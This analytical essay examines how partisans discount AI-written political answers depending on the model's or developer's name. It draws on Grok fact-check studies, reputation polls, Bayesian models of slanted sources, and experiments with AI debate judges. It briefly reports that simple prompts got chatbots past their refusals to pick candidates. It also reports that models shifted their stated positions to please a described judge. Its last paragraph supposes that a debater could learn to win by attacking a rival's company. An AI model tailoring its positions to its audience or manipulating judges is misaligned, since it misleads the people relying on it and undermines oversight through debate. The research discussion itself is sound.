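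Requests are still poor evidence that users believe Grok's answers. Some users tag Grok to mock a post's author. Wack and Warren used an AI model to classify requests from early 2026, and it labeled 24.4% of them as rhetorical or containing no question. They note that Renault and colleagues excluded only about 5% of answers as humorous, so the true share of insincere requests is uncertain. Even a sincere request shows only that the user wanted Grok's answer, and the user may have rejected it after reading it.

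### Fact-checks with and without the name

Renault and colleagues also ran a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans. Reading the models' fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. Participants' reactions differed by party when they knew that a check came from Grok, but reactions to Perplexity's checks did not.

To isolate what the name contributes, let R be the average improvement in Republicans' beliefs after a fact-check and D the average improvement in Democrats'. The name's contribution to the party divide is

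(R − D when readers know the name) − (R − D when they do not).

If only the text mattered, naming the model would not change the gap between Republicans and Democrats, because any slant in the text would affect each party the same way whether or not the model was named. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fact-check from an unnamed model improves beliefs by 10 points in each party, and that adding Grok's name raises this to 13 for Republicans and lowers it to 7 for Democrats. The name has added 6 points to the gap, but the average across both parties is still 10, so a researcher who compared only the averages would conclude that the name made no difference.

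Given who asks Grok for fact-checks, the most likely explanation is that Republicans gave more weight than Democrats did to fact-checks that carried Grok's name. The divide could come from Republicans trusting Grok more, Democrats trusting it less, or both. It could also be small compared with the benefit people in both parties get from a correct fact-check. The experiment is good evidence that a name can matter, but not that it matters as much as the verdict.

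The comparison with Perplexity helps to rule out the explanation that the parties disagree about AI in general. A study described by the University of Colorado Boulder (2026) suggests that they might disagree in this way. In two countries, AI fact-checkers did more than human ones to make people doubt false news, but mainly among progressives, while conservatives reacted about equally to both. Such a disagreement should have divided people over Perplexity as well as Grok. However, many Americans may have no political associations with Perplexity, in which case its name gave them little to react to.

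Readers of a Grok answer on X often have little besides the name to judge it by. Wack and Warren found that only 30.4% of its answers named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 9.8% gave a verdict with no evidence. The bots built by He and colleagues always cited articles that a distrustful reader could check. A name may therefore influence readers more on X than it would when attached to a detailed, well-sourced argument.

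A label that links a model to an opposing group does not always make the model less persuasive. In *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026), researchers told participants which country a model came from before they talked to it. Before the conversation, participants who thought the model was Chinese placed less "human-like" trust in it, the kind of trust one has in a person. But they trusted it just as much to work properly, and afterwards they thought it no less objective. The label did not reduce the model's effect on their attitudes.

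The two results could differ because the nationality experiment involved a whole conversation, in which the model had time to make its case. Or a rival party may matter more to people than a rival country when the subject is domestic politics. In the nationality study, trust did not predict attitudes after the conversation in three of the four conditions, so it may not be a reliable guide to persuasion. In the fourth, people who trusted the model to work properly moved towards its position, while those with more human-like trust moved less. As a hypothesis for later work, the researchers suggest that the second group thought of the model as an agent of a rival country.

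### Grok's text and Grok's name

Grok is a useful case because its name and its text have suggested opposite political slants. Its creators and supporters described it as more "truthful" and "less censored" than its competitors, and according to PsyPost, this gave the public the impression of an "anti-woke" AI. PsyPost also describes an experiment that found Grok's judgments much like those of other leading models. Free Systems reported blind ratings from late summer 2025 that placed Grok's political answers furthest left.

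Republicans were the ones who asked Grok for fact-checks, though they should have been more suspicious of it than Democrats if people judged it by its text. Its fact-checks were no more favorable to Republicans than its political answers, since both Grok and Perplexity were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate. Renault and colleagues note that this matches earlier work with professional fact-checkers and ordinary raters, so it isn't necessarily a bias. Still, Republicans who expected Grok to defend their side would often have found that it rated their side's posts as inaccurate.

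Few Americans use Grok, according to Pew Research Center, so most impressions of it probably come from Musk, news coverage or other people's posts. By contrast, similar shares of Democrats (43%) and Republicans (42%) said they were familiar with ChatGPT in a survey by EMI Research Solutions.

The mismatch in Grok's case dates from 2025 and may not last. In October 2026, the research studio Convovo, led by Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 midterm races and told them to name one candidate without hedging. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports that Grok 4.7 picked the Republican in 92% of its answers and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat in 97%. The two models agreed in fewer than 10% of races.

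Local politics made some difference but did not reverse the pattern. In heavily Democratic districts, Grok picked the Republican in 47 of 72 races (65%), and in heavily Republican districts, GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 (85%).

These percentages measure how consistently each model favoured one party, not how strongly. A model would pick Democrats 100% of the time whether it rated them slightly or far above Republicans in every race. By contrast, readers in the blind ratings could say that an answer had no slant. Those readers also judged arguments about policy, while Convovo asked about candidates. Grok could still lean left in essays on health care, as it often did on policy questions in the Washington Post's test, while recommending Republicans for Congress.

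Grok's choices seem to have depended heavily on what it found online. Its search results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of answers, the website of the conservative group Turning Point Action in 23%, and posts on X in 41%, along with nonpartisan sites such as Ballotpedia. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) reports that without web access, Grok refused to choose in 27 of 30 cases. The researchers also found that some requests to Grok contained extra instructions that users could not see. A company can therefore change a model's slant considerably by changing its sources or instructions, without changing its name or version number.

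The same name can also cover products that behave differently. Convovo accessed the models through the interface for software developers, and OpenAI objected that this does not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account of the study, reports that the consumer apps declined to choose a candidate. Parikh later got around these refusals with simple prompts, and the apps' recommendations largely matched his earlier results. Renault and colleagues also found that versions of Grok on the developer interface agreed with human fact-checkers more often than the Grok bot on X did. Someone who has seen only the bot on X may have the wrong expectations of another product called Grok.

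### Company reputations in each party

Surveys about companies measure more broadly what people associate with a name. In one, the Axios Harris Poll, OpenAI's lead among Republicans grew from 1 point to 12 in two years, while Anthropic's party gap was 1 point.

To produce the ranking, The Harris Poll first asked 6,226 Americans which companies had the best and worst reputations, and made a list of the 100 they mentioned most. Between 13 February and 3 March 2026, it asked another 18,523 people to rate two companies each, out of those they knew at least somewhat, on six dimensions of reputation. Each company's score rests on about 325 people, and only some of those belong to each party. If 110 Republicans and 110 Democrats rated a company, and individual scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin of error for the party gap would be

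1.96 × 20 × √(1/110 + 1/110) ≈ 5.3 points.

These inputs are assumptions, but they suggest which gaps to take seriously. OpenAI's 12-point gap would be well outside the margin of error. The 11-point change since 2024 would be too, since the margin for a change between two such polls is about 7.5 points. Anthropic's gap is too small to show which party views the company more favorably. A modest preference in either party would be consistent with it, so one cannot conclude that Republicans and Democrats regard the company equally well.

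John Gerzema, the head of The Harris Poll, told Axios that for a decade its surveys had placed big technology companies further to the left, and that the AI companies, "with the exception of Anthropic", had since shifted to the right. He was describing how each party regards the companies, so the shift could have happened even if no model's answers had changed. The gap between the parties' views also widened for Nvidia and TikTok. Nvidia makes the chips that AI models run on, and few people have read political text produced by it, so its gap is very unlikely to be a reaction to slanted text. This makes it less likely that slanted text explains OpenAI's gap.

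The Harris Poll attributes the shift to Democrats' worries about lost jobs and concentrated wealth, and to the Trump administration's enthusiasm for AI. In its 2026 surveys, 40% of Democrats expected AI to harm their careers and wages, compared with 32% of Republicans, and 44% of Republicans said their opinion of AI had improved in the past year, compared with 35% of Democrats. Someone could like or dislike the AI industry for these reasons without having a view on whether ChatGPT writes fairly about abortion. The OpenAI figure may be weak evidence of a reaction to its leaders' donations, because the figures for companies whose leaders did not make those donations moved in the same direction.

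A Democrat who dislikes OpenAI for its effect on jobs may still believe ChatGPT's answers and use it often. Democrats think less well of most AI companies than Republicans do, but the economists Bloom and Makridis reported in 2026 that Democrats use AI more at work. Their jobs may explain this, since office work offers more uses for a chatbot, but the reputation scores don't show that Democrats avoid AI.

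Later polls have asked which party voters trust to handle AI. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports a small Republican advantage in a New York Times/Siena poll from September. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found a small Democratic advantage in early October, although Republicans still viewed AI more favourably than Americans overall. Opinion of AI had also shifted within a month, from 42% favourable and 51% unfavourable to 46% favourable and 45% unfavourable. The two polls used different samples and wording, so they cannot show that voters changed sides between September and October, but they suggest that neither party has a secure lead on the issue. Because both polls concern AI in general, they also cannot show whether the gaps for OpenAI and Anthropic have changed since March.

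### How developers acquired political associations

Three disputes have given Americans reasons to connect AI companies with a party. In July 2025, Trump signed an executive order against "woke AI", which reflected a complaint from the right about what models write and applied to the whole industry. The QuitGPT campaign came from the left and targeted OpenAI, whose leaders had donated to Trump's causes. In 2026, Anthropic fell out with the administration because it refused to lift its safeguards.

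Only the executive order concerns the slant of models' answers. A person could hear about the OpenAI donations or Anthropic's refusal without learning anything about how ChatGPT or Claude discusses immigration.

It is unclear how much such facts about developers affect persuasion. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, adding Sam Altman's donations and a photograph to a claim about biased training data made only a small and uncertain difference. But every participant who read about the donations had also read that ChatGPT was biased against their party, so the effect of the donations alone is unknown. The experiment also did not test the case of a company whose leaders support one party while its model's answers lean towards the other.

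Developers could try to remove the conflict by matching their models' text to the politics of whoever is in power. Brookings warns that pressure on chatbots to please the administration by leaning conservative would fundamentally undermine trust. A company that gave in might gain little among Republicans who never read its answers closely, and lose Democrats who heard about the decision.

### Whether the text predicts the effect of the name

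The record of three developers does not support the simplest prediction, which is that Republicans will distrust the names of models whose answers lean left and Democrats the names of those whose answers lean right.

| Developer | Slant of its models' answers | How the parties differ over the name |
|---|---|---|
| Musk's AI company (Grok) | Furthest left in blind ratings in late summer 2025; picked Republicans in 92% of forced choices in October 2026 | Republicans more likely than Democrats to ask it for fact-checks in 2025; reactions split by party when readers knew the name |
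| OpenAI | Left in blind ratings in 2025; picked Democrats in 97% of forced choices in October 2026 | Reputation 12 points higher among Republicans in early 2026 |
| Anthropic | One-sidedly left less often than OpenAI's in the Washington Post's 2026 test | Reputation gap of 1 point in early 2026 |

OpenAI is the clearest counterexample to the prediction, since Republicans think better of the company than Democrats do, although its models lean left. Grok was also a counterexample in 2025. If Republicans still prefer Grok, the 2026 results would fit the prediction better, but even then people would have associated the name with a political side before the text leaned that way.

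The politics of a company's leaders look like a better guide. Musk is prominent on the right, OpenAI's leaders have donated to Trump's causes, and Anthropic fought with the administration and did not share the industry's shift towards Republicans. But this explanation came after the results, and it rests on three companies and two very different measures. An industry-wide trend would explain OpenAI's gap just as well. A fairer test would be to predict how each party will react to other developers, such as Google or Meta, and then run the experiment with and without the developers' names.

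Associations with a name can also change faster than researchers can publish. The party gap in OpenAI's scores went from almost nothing to large in two years, and The Harris Poll finished collecting its 2026 scores in early March. An experiment that uses company names should ask participants, when it runs, which way they think each company leans and how they know.

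## Whether discounting a slanted model is an error

A reader who trusts an answer less after learning which company's model wrote it may be making a mistake or using relevant information. People react similarly to news sources. Gallup and the Knight Foundation showed participants recent articles from outlets such as the Associated Press, Fox News and Breitbart, but named the outlet for only some of them. News Co/Lab's *How media brands affect people's trust in news* (2018) reports that participants who knew the outlet trusted the articles less. The experiment shows that outlet names affect trust, but it doesn't establish whether readers were wrong to take them into account.

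Critical thinking textbooks have long listed the ad hominem argument, which attacks the speaker instead of the claim, as a fallacy. If ChatGPT argues that immigrants create jobs as well as fill them, because they spend their wages, the reasoning is just as good as it would be in a conservative economist's column. A judge who dismisses it because OpenAI built the model misses whatever is true in it. She can also protect any belief this way, since she can nearly always find something suspect about whoever challenges it. The people whom DiGiuseppe and Robison warned about ChatGPT's politics held more firmly to beliefs that most economists reject.

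The defence of discounting starts from the fact that people can check little of what they are told. Someone who reads that a study found no effect of immigration on wages will rarely look up the study, let alone redo it, so she has to decide how far to trust the source. If she ignores a slant she knows about, the source can shift her beliefs further by slanting its reports more. On this view, giving every source equal weight isn't fair-minded, because it ignores what she knows about their slants.

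### What a report is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes the disagreement more precise. Suppose a factual question has a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer, and a model reports that the left answer is right. The listener should multiply her odds on the left answer by

P(report | left answer right) / P(report | left answer wrong).

The top number is the chance that the model would give this report if the left answer were right, and the bottom number is the chance that it would do so if the left answer were wrong. In an example with made-up numbers, a listener starts at even odds. A neutral model backs the left answer 90% of the time when that answer is right and 20% of the time when it is wrong. Its report multiplies her odds by 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5, which raises her confidence in the left answer from 50% to 82%. A left-slanted model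 also backs the left answer 90% of the time when that answer is right, but 60% of the time when it is wrong. Its report multiplies her odds by only 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, which raises her confidence from 50% to 60%.

She is right to move 32 points in one case and 10 in the other, even though she heard the same sentence in both. She discounted the slanted model's report but did not reject it, since she still moved 10 points in response.

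How much to discount a report also depends on which side it favors. Suppose the left-slanted model favors the right-leaning answer 10% of the time when the left-leaning answer is correct and 40% of the time when it is wrong. If the model favors the right-leaning answer, her belief in the left-leaning one should fall from 50% to 20%, three times as far as it would have moved had the model favored the left-leaning answer, as expected. A listener who discounts everything a left-leaning model writes, including arguments for the right-leaning answer, is therefore not following Bayes' rule.

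The calculation depends on how often a model would back the left answer when that answer is wrong. Readers of both parties see a left lean in most models' answers, but their ratings don't measure this rate. It could be that a liberal-sounding model almost never gets a fact wrong, while the errors of one that sounds balanced all favour one party.

### Arguments a listener can check

The formula treats the model's answer as testimony, a statement whose weight comes from the speaker. An argument can be different. If a debater reasons that a city with a fixed number of flats and more tenants will have higher rents, the listener can follow the step herself. Once she has established that a piece of evidence E holds, learning that a particular speaker also asserts E changes nothing:

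P(answer right | E, speaker reports E) = P(answer right | E).

The case against discounting is strongest when a listener can check each step of an argument herself, but few political arguments consist only of such steps. A debater who cites a wage study is asking the listener to check the inference but trust the study, and the debater's slant is relevant to whether she should trust it. A listener may also overlook a flaw in a step she thinks she has checked. If a skilled advocate wrote the step, she has some reason to look harder, but not to reject it if she then finds no flaw.

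Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, tested how people combine the strength of an argument with the reliability of its source. Participants read dialogues in which Dave tells Jimmy that a drug is safe. In some versions Dave had read about fifty experiments that found no side effects, and in others about one. His source was either the journal *Science* or a circular email. Both the evidence and the source affected how convincing people found Dave, and the better source added more to the strong argument than to the weak one. The Bayesian account predicts this pattern, because an unreliable source limits how much even excellent evidence should change someone's belief. Participants could not check the experiments, so they had good reason to care where Dave had read about them.

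### True facts that the speaker chose

A common case in politics falls between testimony and a checkable argument. Each fact is true, but the speaker chose which facts to mention. *Media Bias in the Marketplace* (Gentzkow, Shapiro and Stone, 2014) gives the example of news reports on a 2003 battle in the Iraqi city of Samarra. Fox News reported that American troops had killed at least 54 Iraqis and captured eight others while fending off ambushes. The New York Times put the dead at "as many as 54" and added that Iraqis disputed the figure and were angry. Al Jazeera reported that the only corpses at the city's hospital were those of civilians, including a child. These details could all be accurate, yet they leave very different impressions.

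The economists call this filtering, and distinguish it from distortion, in which a source misreports what it knows. A reader can sometimes undo distortion. For example, if she knows that a source always exaggerates a figure by a certain amount, she can subtract that amount. Filtering is harder to undo because she doesn't know what the source left out. Gentzkow, Shapiro and Stone also quote the political theorist Anthony Downs, who thought all reporting is biased in this sense because every reporter has to choose what to include.

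The way a model selects facts can greatly affect how much they should persuade a listener. Suppose ten facts bear on a question, and seven of them favour the left answer if it is right, but only four do if it is wrong. If a model picks three facts at random, the chance that all three favour the left answer is about 29% if that answer is right and 3% if it is wrong. A listener who began at even odds and saw three such facts should now be about 90% confident in the left answer. But if the model always looks for three facts that favour the left answer, it will find them whether or not that answer is right, so her confidence should stay at 50%. She could not tell how the model chose the facts by checking that each one is true.

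The example assumes that every fact has the same modest weight, but a single fact can be decisive. Gentzkow, Shapiro and Stone imagine an outlet that can hide scandals but cannot invent them. If the outlet leans left and reports a scandal in the right-wing party, a reader should believe it completely, but she should be suspicious when it reports nothing. If a left-wing scandal, a right-wing scandal and no scandal were equally likely, and the outlet hides all left-wing scandals but no right-wing ones, there is a 50% chance of a left-wing scandal when it reports nothing.

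A reader who knows that a model selects its facts should still accept them, but give less weight to how many point the same way and consider what the model left out.

### Why a biased adviser can be useful

Economists and political scientists have studied the same problem in human advisers. Calvert (1985) modelled a decision maker who uses imperfect advice and wants only to make the best choice. He showed that under some reasonable conditions she should prefer a biased source, even if its advice is no easier to get than anyone else's. *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) applies the idea to foreign policy. If an adviser who usually favours a policy recommends against it, the leader gets a clearer warning than a neutral adviser could have given.

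To see how this could apply to chatbots, suppose a conservative is 70% sure that her side's answer to a factual question is right, and she can consult either a right-slanted or a left-slanted model. Each model has the correct answer 60% of the time and reports it; otherwise, it gives its own side's answer. She can expect to be right 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 88% of the time if she follows the right-slanted model, and 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 = 72% if she follows the left-slanted one. The right-slanted model is more useful to her because it contradicts her only when it has the correct answer and hers is wrong.

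*Audi Alteram Partem*, a working paper that tested such sources in an experiment, derives the same rule that a Bayesian does better with the like-minded source unless the opposing one is sufficiently more reliable. The conservatives who picked the right-leaning fact-checker in the study by He and colleagues were therefore not necessarily avoiding the truth. But the advantage of a like-minded source disappears if they ignore it when it contradicts them. The advantage can also reverse when a source omits evidence instead of reporting falsely, because a listener then has most to gain from evidence against her current view, which an opposing source may be more likely to supply.

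People don't reliably notice the difference. Charness, Oprea and Yuksel (2018) had participants choose between two openly biased sources, some of which could send false signals while others could withhold true ones. Caltech's summary of the experiment reports that participants often chose the less useful source, and that their most common mistake was to pick whichever source was biased towards what they already believed.

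Prior beliefs also affect how good a source seems. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's *Media Bias and Reputation* (2005), readers don't know how well informed an outlet is and use its reports to judge. Suppose a language model is equally likely to be always right or to pick between two answers at random. If it gives the left-leaning answer, someone who already thought that answer 80% likely to be correct should put the chance that the model is always right at 62%, while someone who thought it 20% likely should put it at 29%. Both estimates are fair, because a well-informed source is less likely to say something false, and each person is using her best estimate of what is false.

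This gives a news outlet a reason to tell readers what they already believe, which can leave everyone worse off in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model. They predict less bias where readers later get independent evidence of the truth. Readers can check a weather forecast the next day, but evidence about the long-run effect of immigration on wages arrives slowly if at all, so a language model's reputation on that subject may depend largely on whether its readers already agreed with it.

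### How voters treat newspaper endorsements

Voters seem to discount predictable advice roughly as Bayes' rule requires. In *Media Bias and Influence*, Chiang and Knight (2011) examined whether newspapers' endorsements of presidential candidates had less effect when readers could predict them. The working-paper version, Knight and Chiang (2008), covers 32,014 people interviewed for the National Annenberg Election Surveys before the elections of 2000 and 2004. Interviewers questioned new people every day and asked which newspaper they read most, so the economists could compare readers interviewed before their newspaper's endorsement with other readers of the same newspaper interviewed afterwards.

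They measured each newspaper's lean as the probability that it would endorse the Democrat, estimated from its owner and from its readers' voting plans before the endorsement appeared. They then tested whether surprising endorsements moved readers more than expected ones.

| Newspaper, 2000 | Estimated chance of endorsing Gore | Endorsed | Readers moved towards the endorsed candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
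| New York Times | 90% | Gore | 0.5% |
| Washington Post | 54% | Gore | 2.1% |
| Denver Post | 35% | Gore | 3.1% |
| Chicago Sun-Times | 58% | Bush | 2.7% |
| Dallas Morning News | 17% | Bush | 0.9% |

The last column comes from applying one estimated effect to every paper, so it illustrates the result and does not confirm it paper by paper. In the economists' model, a newspaper learns something about the candidates' quality and endorses the Democrat if the news is good enough to pass its own threshold, which is lower for a left-leaning paper. A reader who knows the threshold p should give a Democratic endorsement a weight of

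φ(p) / P(paper endorses the Democrat),

where φ(p) is the height of the standard bell curve at p. For the New York Times this is 0.176 / 0.90, or about 0.2. For an endorsement of Bush by the same paper, the bottom number would be 0.10 and the weight nine times as large. The estimates imply that such an endorsement would have moved about 5% of the paper's readers. Since it would also have been nine times less likely than an endorsement of Gore, the two effects cancel out on average. If readers discount fully, a slanted newspaper can inform them but cannot steadily push them towards its side.

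Knight and Chiang tested this by estimating the effect of surprise alongside a constant effect that every endorsement would have if readers ignored slant. Surprise accounted for all the influence they found, and the constant effect was indistinguishable from zero. To check whether moderate papers just have more persuadable readers, they looked only at readers who called themselves moderate, and the effect of surprise was larger.

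The evidence is suggestive but somewhat fragile. The effect was clear in 2004 but not in 2000. It was only marginally significant when the economists allowed for separate trends among each paper's readers, and it was no longer significant when they estimated a paper's lean from local residents' politics instead of its readers'. They also inferred each paper's lean rather than asking readers how they perceived it.

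Experiments with chatbots are less consistent on this point. He et al. found something similar for true headlines: a bot's political distance from the reader did harm mainly when the headline was also politically distant from the reader. But DiGiuseppe and Robison's warning appeared to work even when ChatGPT argued against the side it supposedly favoured, although by Bayes' rule arguing against that side should have made ChatGPT more convincing. This tentative result suggests that some participants were reacting to a speaker they disliked rather than working out what its bias implied.

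### When discounting becomes an error

Sensible discounting requires a roughly correct idea of the slant, because someone can apply Bayes' rule perfectly and still end up badly wrong if her estimate of the slant is far off. The Benton Institute's *Biased News Media or Biased Readers?* describes an experiment in which readers' own biases distorted their ratings of news, and the people who distrusted the media most tended to be the most biased readers.

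Even a slight bias can lead to this mistake. *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources* (Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang, 2024) models people who judge sources by how often they match their own reasoning, which they wrongly believe to be unbiased. On most public questions that reasoning is weak. If a person's reasoning has a correlation of only 0.1 with the truth, even a perfect source will have a correlation of only 0.1 with that reasoning. If the reasoning also leans slightly to the right, with a correlation of 0.05 with the conservative position, a source that repeats that position and has no information about the truth will show a correlation of 0.05. The person will then think the uninformative source is half as accurate as the perfect one. In the model, reading a wide range of sources does not necessarily correct this, because the person judges all of them by the same faulty standard.

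A listener who is right about a model's slant can also make an error by discounting a claim she could check for herself. If a left-leaning model points out an arithmetic mistake in a budget, its politics may be a reason to redo the sum, but they don't affect whether the sum is correct.

Counting the slant twice is a harder error to spot. A listener may lower her opinion of an answer's argument because it omits the other side's case, then lower it again because the model is "liberal". If by "liberal" she means only that the model omits the other side's case, she has already allowed for that.

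Something similar happens when people use one report to judge both the question and the source. In the earlier example, the model is equally likely to be an expert or a guesser, and the reader thinks the left answer is 20% likely. When the model backs that answer, her belief in it should rise to 43%, and her estimate that the model is an expert should fall from 50% to 29%. If she then starts again from 20% and reweighs the same report using the 29% figure, she counts the report twice and reaches only 31%. A reader who began at 80% should rise to 92%, but would reach 94% by making the same mistake. Correct updating narrows the gap between the two readers from 60 points to 49, while double counting widens it to 63.

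Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, found that participants trusted a source less after it made an unexpected claim and gave less weight to claims from sources they trusted less. It is reasonable to make both adjustments once. Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang cite a model by Cheng and Hsiaw in which people incorrectly combine their judgments of the source and the claim, and remain polarised as a result.

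### How two people can update correctly and move apart

If a Democrat thinks a model is neutral and a Republican thinks it slants left, the same report can lead them to disagree even when neither makes a mistake. With the earlier numbers, both start out 50% confident in the left answer, and after reading the report the Democrat is at 82% and the Republican at 60%. Both have moved towards the left answer, but they are now 22 points apart.

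Their beliefs can also move in opposite directions. Suppose the model offers one weak argument for the left answer. The Democrat thinks the model mentions whatever it comes across, and so treats this as slight support. The Republican thinks it searches hard for left-leaning arguments and would have found a strong one 80% of the time if the left answer were right, but only 40% of the time if it were wrong. The lack of a strong argument therefore multiplies her odds on the left answer by 0.2 / 0.6, and her belief in it falls from 50% to 25%.

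*Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) sets out when people can rationally draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence. Its simplest example is an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones. Two onlookers agree that white is winning, but one thinks Smith is playing white and the other thinks he is playing black, so they draw opposite conclusions about who is the better player. For this to happen, the onlookers must differ about something besides the question itself. If two people agree on how a model behaves and disagree only about immigration, the same answer from the model must move both of them in the same direction or move neither.

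Jern and colleagues apply this to a 1979 experiment in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same two conflicting studies of whether it deters crime, and each group became more convinced of its own view. Suppose Alice thinks it 80% likely that the penalty deters crime, and also 80% likely that most experts disagree with her. Suppose she also thinks that studies tend to find the truth when the experts are right, but come out either way when the experts are wrong, because researchers are biased. Conflicting results then suggest that the experts are wrong. Since Alice thinks the experts probably disagree with her, her confidence that the penalty deters crime rises from 80% to 88%. Bob, who holds the opposite beliefs, goes from 20% to 12%. Jern and colleagues don't claim that the participants reasoned like this, only that the results can't rule it out.

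Other researchers have tested such explanations more directly. *Bayesian Belief Polarization due to Differential Perceptions of Source Independence* reports a preregistered experiment in which two groups of sources gave conflicting testimony. Beliefs could polarise when people disagreed about which group's members had reached their conclusions more independently. *Rational Irrationality* (2016) found that a small group of American conservatives who actively distrusted climate scientists moved away from the scientific consensus after hearing about it. The Bayesian model fits their behaviour, but it takes their distrust as given, so it can't show that it was deserved.

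Correct updating also can't explain every shift in belief, because a Bayesian can't expect in advance to move in a particular direction. Before the left-slanted model answers, the even-odds listener should expect a 75% chance that it backs the left answer, which would raise her confidence in that answer to 60%, and a 25% chance that it backs the right answer, which would lower her confidence in the left answer to 20%. The average is 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 20 = 50%, where she started. Dorst argues in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian* that people's political beliefs often do move predictably, as they sort themselves into ideological groups, and that standard rational models therefore miss part of what is happening. A Republican who could predict that a month of arguing with ChatGPT would leave her more conservative, whatever it told her, would not be discounting its slant correctly.

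## Whether judges of AI debates would discount a debater for its politics

Real judges may not discount a slanted debater by the amount Bayes' rule prescribes. A search of the main archive of AI preprints found no judged debate in which researchers varied the name of the model or its developer. Any answer is therefore an inference from debates between unnamed debaters and from experiments in which people or AI models rated labelled text outside a debate.

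### Debates on a divisive subject

Among studies with human judges, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to addressing whether judges discount a debater for its politics. The researchers surveyed 650 Americans about COVID-19 and selected 34 with mainstream beliefs and 34 sceptics, who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. These 68 people judged whether claims were true, for example that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. The 121 claims came from a collection that experts had checked against scientific articles.

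Each judge first gave a verdict on a claim, with a confidence score. Two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o then debated for three rounds, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. The judge could question either debater after each round, and gave a second verdict at the end. The debaters could cite both reliable and misleading sources, which the judges could not read. For comparison, judges also heard from a single GPT-4o adviser, who argued for the right answer about half the time.

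| Judges' prior beliefs | Accuracy before and after a debate | Accuracy before and after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All judges | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups. The larger figure in the abstract for mainstream judges, 15.2 points, is the gap between their final accuracy after a debate and after a single adviser. That gap may overstate the advantage of debate, because the debates came second and the researchers chose 51 of the original 68 judges for them, favouring people who had engaged thoughtfully the first time.

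The sceptics' gain suggests that people with strong and often mistaken beliefs can still learn from a debate, but it does not show how they would treat a debater whose politics they disliked. The judges read arguments from "Debater A" and "Debater B", which were the same model, so a judge who guessed that she was reading ChatGPT had the same reason to distrust both. The judges' own politics also seem to have mattered little. When Rahman and colleagues looked for characteristics that helped predict accuracy after a debate, their selection procedure dropped political leaning, though it kept whether a judge lived in a city, a suburb or the country.

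### Why a debate might limit discounting

In the immigration debate, a lot decided the sides, so the side a debater argues is no evidence of its lean:

P(argues for more | leans left) = P(argues for more | leans right) = 1/2.

A judge may have formed an opinion of OpenAI elsewhere, but hearing its model defend immigration should not change that opinion.

Even when a model freely chooses its side, the choice might reveal little about its politics. In a 2025 experiment on moral dilemmas and questions of opinion, Carro and colleagues let models pick which position to defend after describing a judge whose outlook conflicted with the model's own view. The models often switched to the position the judge seemed likely to favour, but did so much less often when they were given no description of the judge. A model that chose to argue for immigration might therefore have done so because it expected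 a liberal judge.

A debate also weakens the main reason for discounting a slanted source, that it may leave out facts, because supplying those facts can help the opponent win. In one of Rahman and colleagues' debates, the claim was that most people who recover from COVID-19 make antibodies. Debater B stressed that some patients in a study had undetectable antibody levels, and debater A answered that 94% of the patients in that study had higher levels than uninfected people. The judge found debater A convincing.

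Their figures suggest that an opponent can help judges considerably. Among mainstream judges who began with the right answer, about 60% abandoned it after a single adviser argued for the wrong one. In the debates, where one debater also argued for the wrong answer, only 13% of such judges abandoned the right one (8.6% of all sessions, out of the 64.2% in which the judge began right). Some of the difference may come from the selection of more thoughtful judges for the debates, but the difference is large. However, an opponent can correct only the omissions it notices, and a judge who distrusts AI in general may not believe the correction.

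Using one model for both sides, as Rahman and colleagues did, would also stop a judge's general distrust of a company from giving either debater an advantage.

### Why judges might discount a debater anyway

People tend to infer a speaker's real attitude from what he says even when they know his situation explains it, which psychologists call correspondence bias. Judges may do the same with AI debaters, even when they know the sides were assigned, but no study seems to have tested this. If they do, a Republican judge would take the OpenAI model's arguments for more immigration as confirmation that it is liberal, and might discount it more as the debate went on.

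A judge could accept that the sides were assigned at random and still suspect that a left-leaning model argues a conservative case half-heartedly. Carro and colleagues found some evidence for this suspicion, as all four models they tested were more persuasive when defending a position they already held. But when GPT-5 compared pairs of arguments by the same model, without being told which matched the model's own view, it rated the ones that went against that view as clearer and more relevant. The researchers suggest that arguing against a belief may produce more elaborate text, as lying sometimes does in people. Both results come from AI judges, so human judges might not notice any difference.

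Even if the suspicion is correct, it does not justify marking the debater down. A weak argument already looks weak in the transcript. If the judge also believes that the model left out better arguments for the conservative answer, she should think that answer is stronger than the transcript suggests. Lowering her opinion of it would penalise conservatives for the model's supposed liberal bias.

A debater could also bring up its opponent's origins. The Anthropic model might point out that OpenAI's president gave millions to a group supporting Trump, and the OpenAI model might reply that Anthropic fought the Trump administration. Both statements would be true. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that a similar message about ChatGPT reduced its persuasive effect by 28%. A debater trained to win could learn that such attacks work. An accusation from a rival should carry less weight than one from researchers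 with no stake in the outcome, and the accused debater could answer it. But the exchange would still shift the judge's attention from immigration to the companies.

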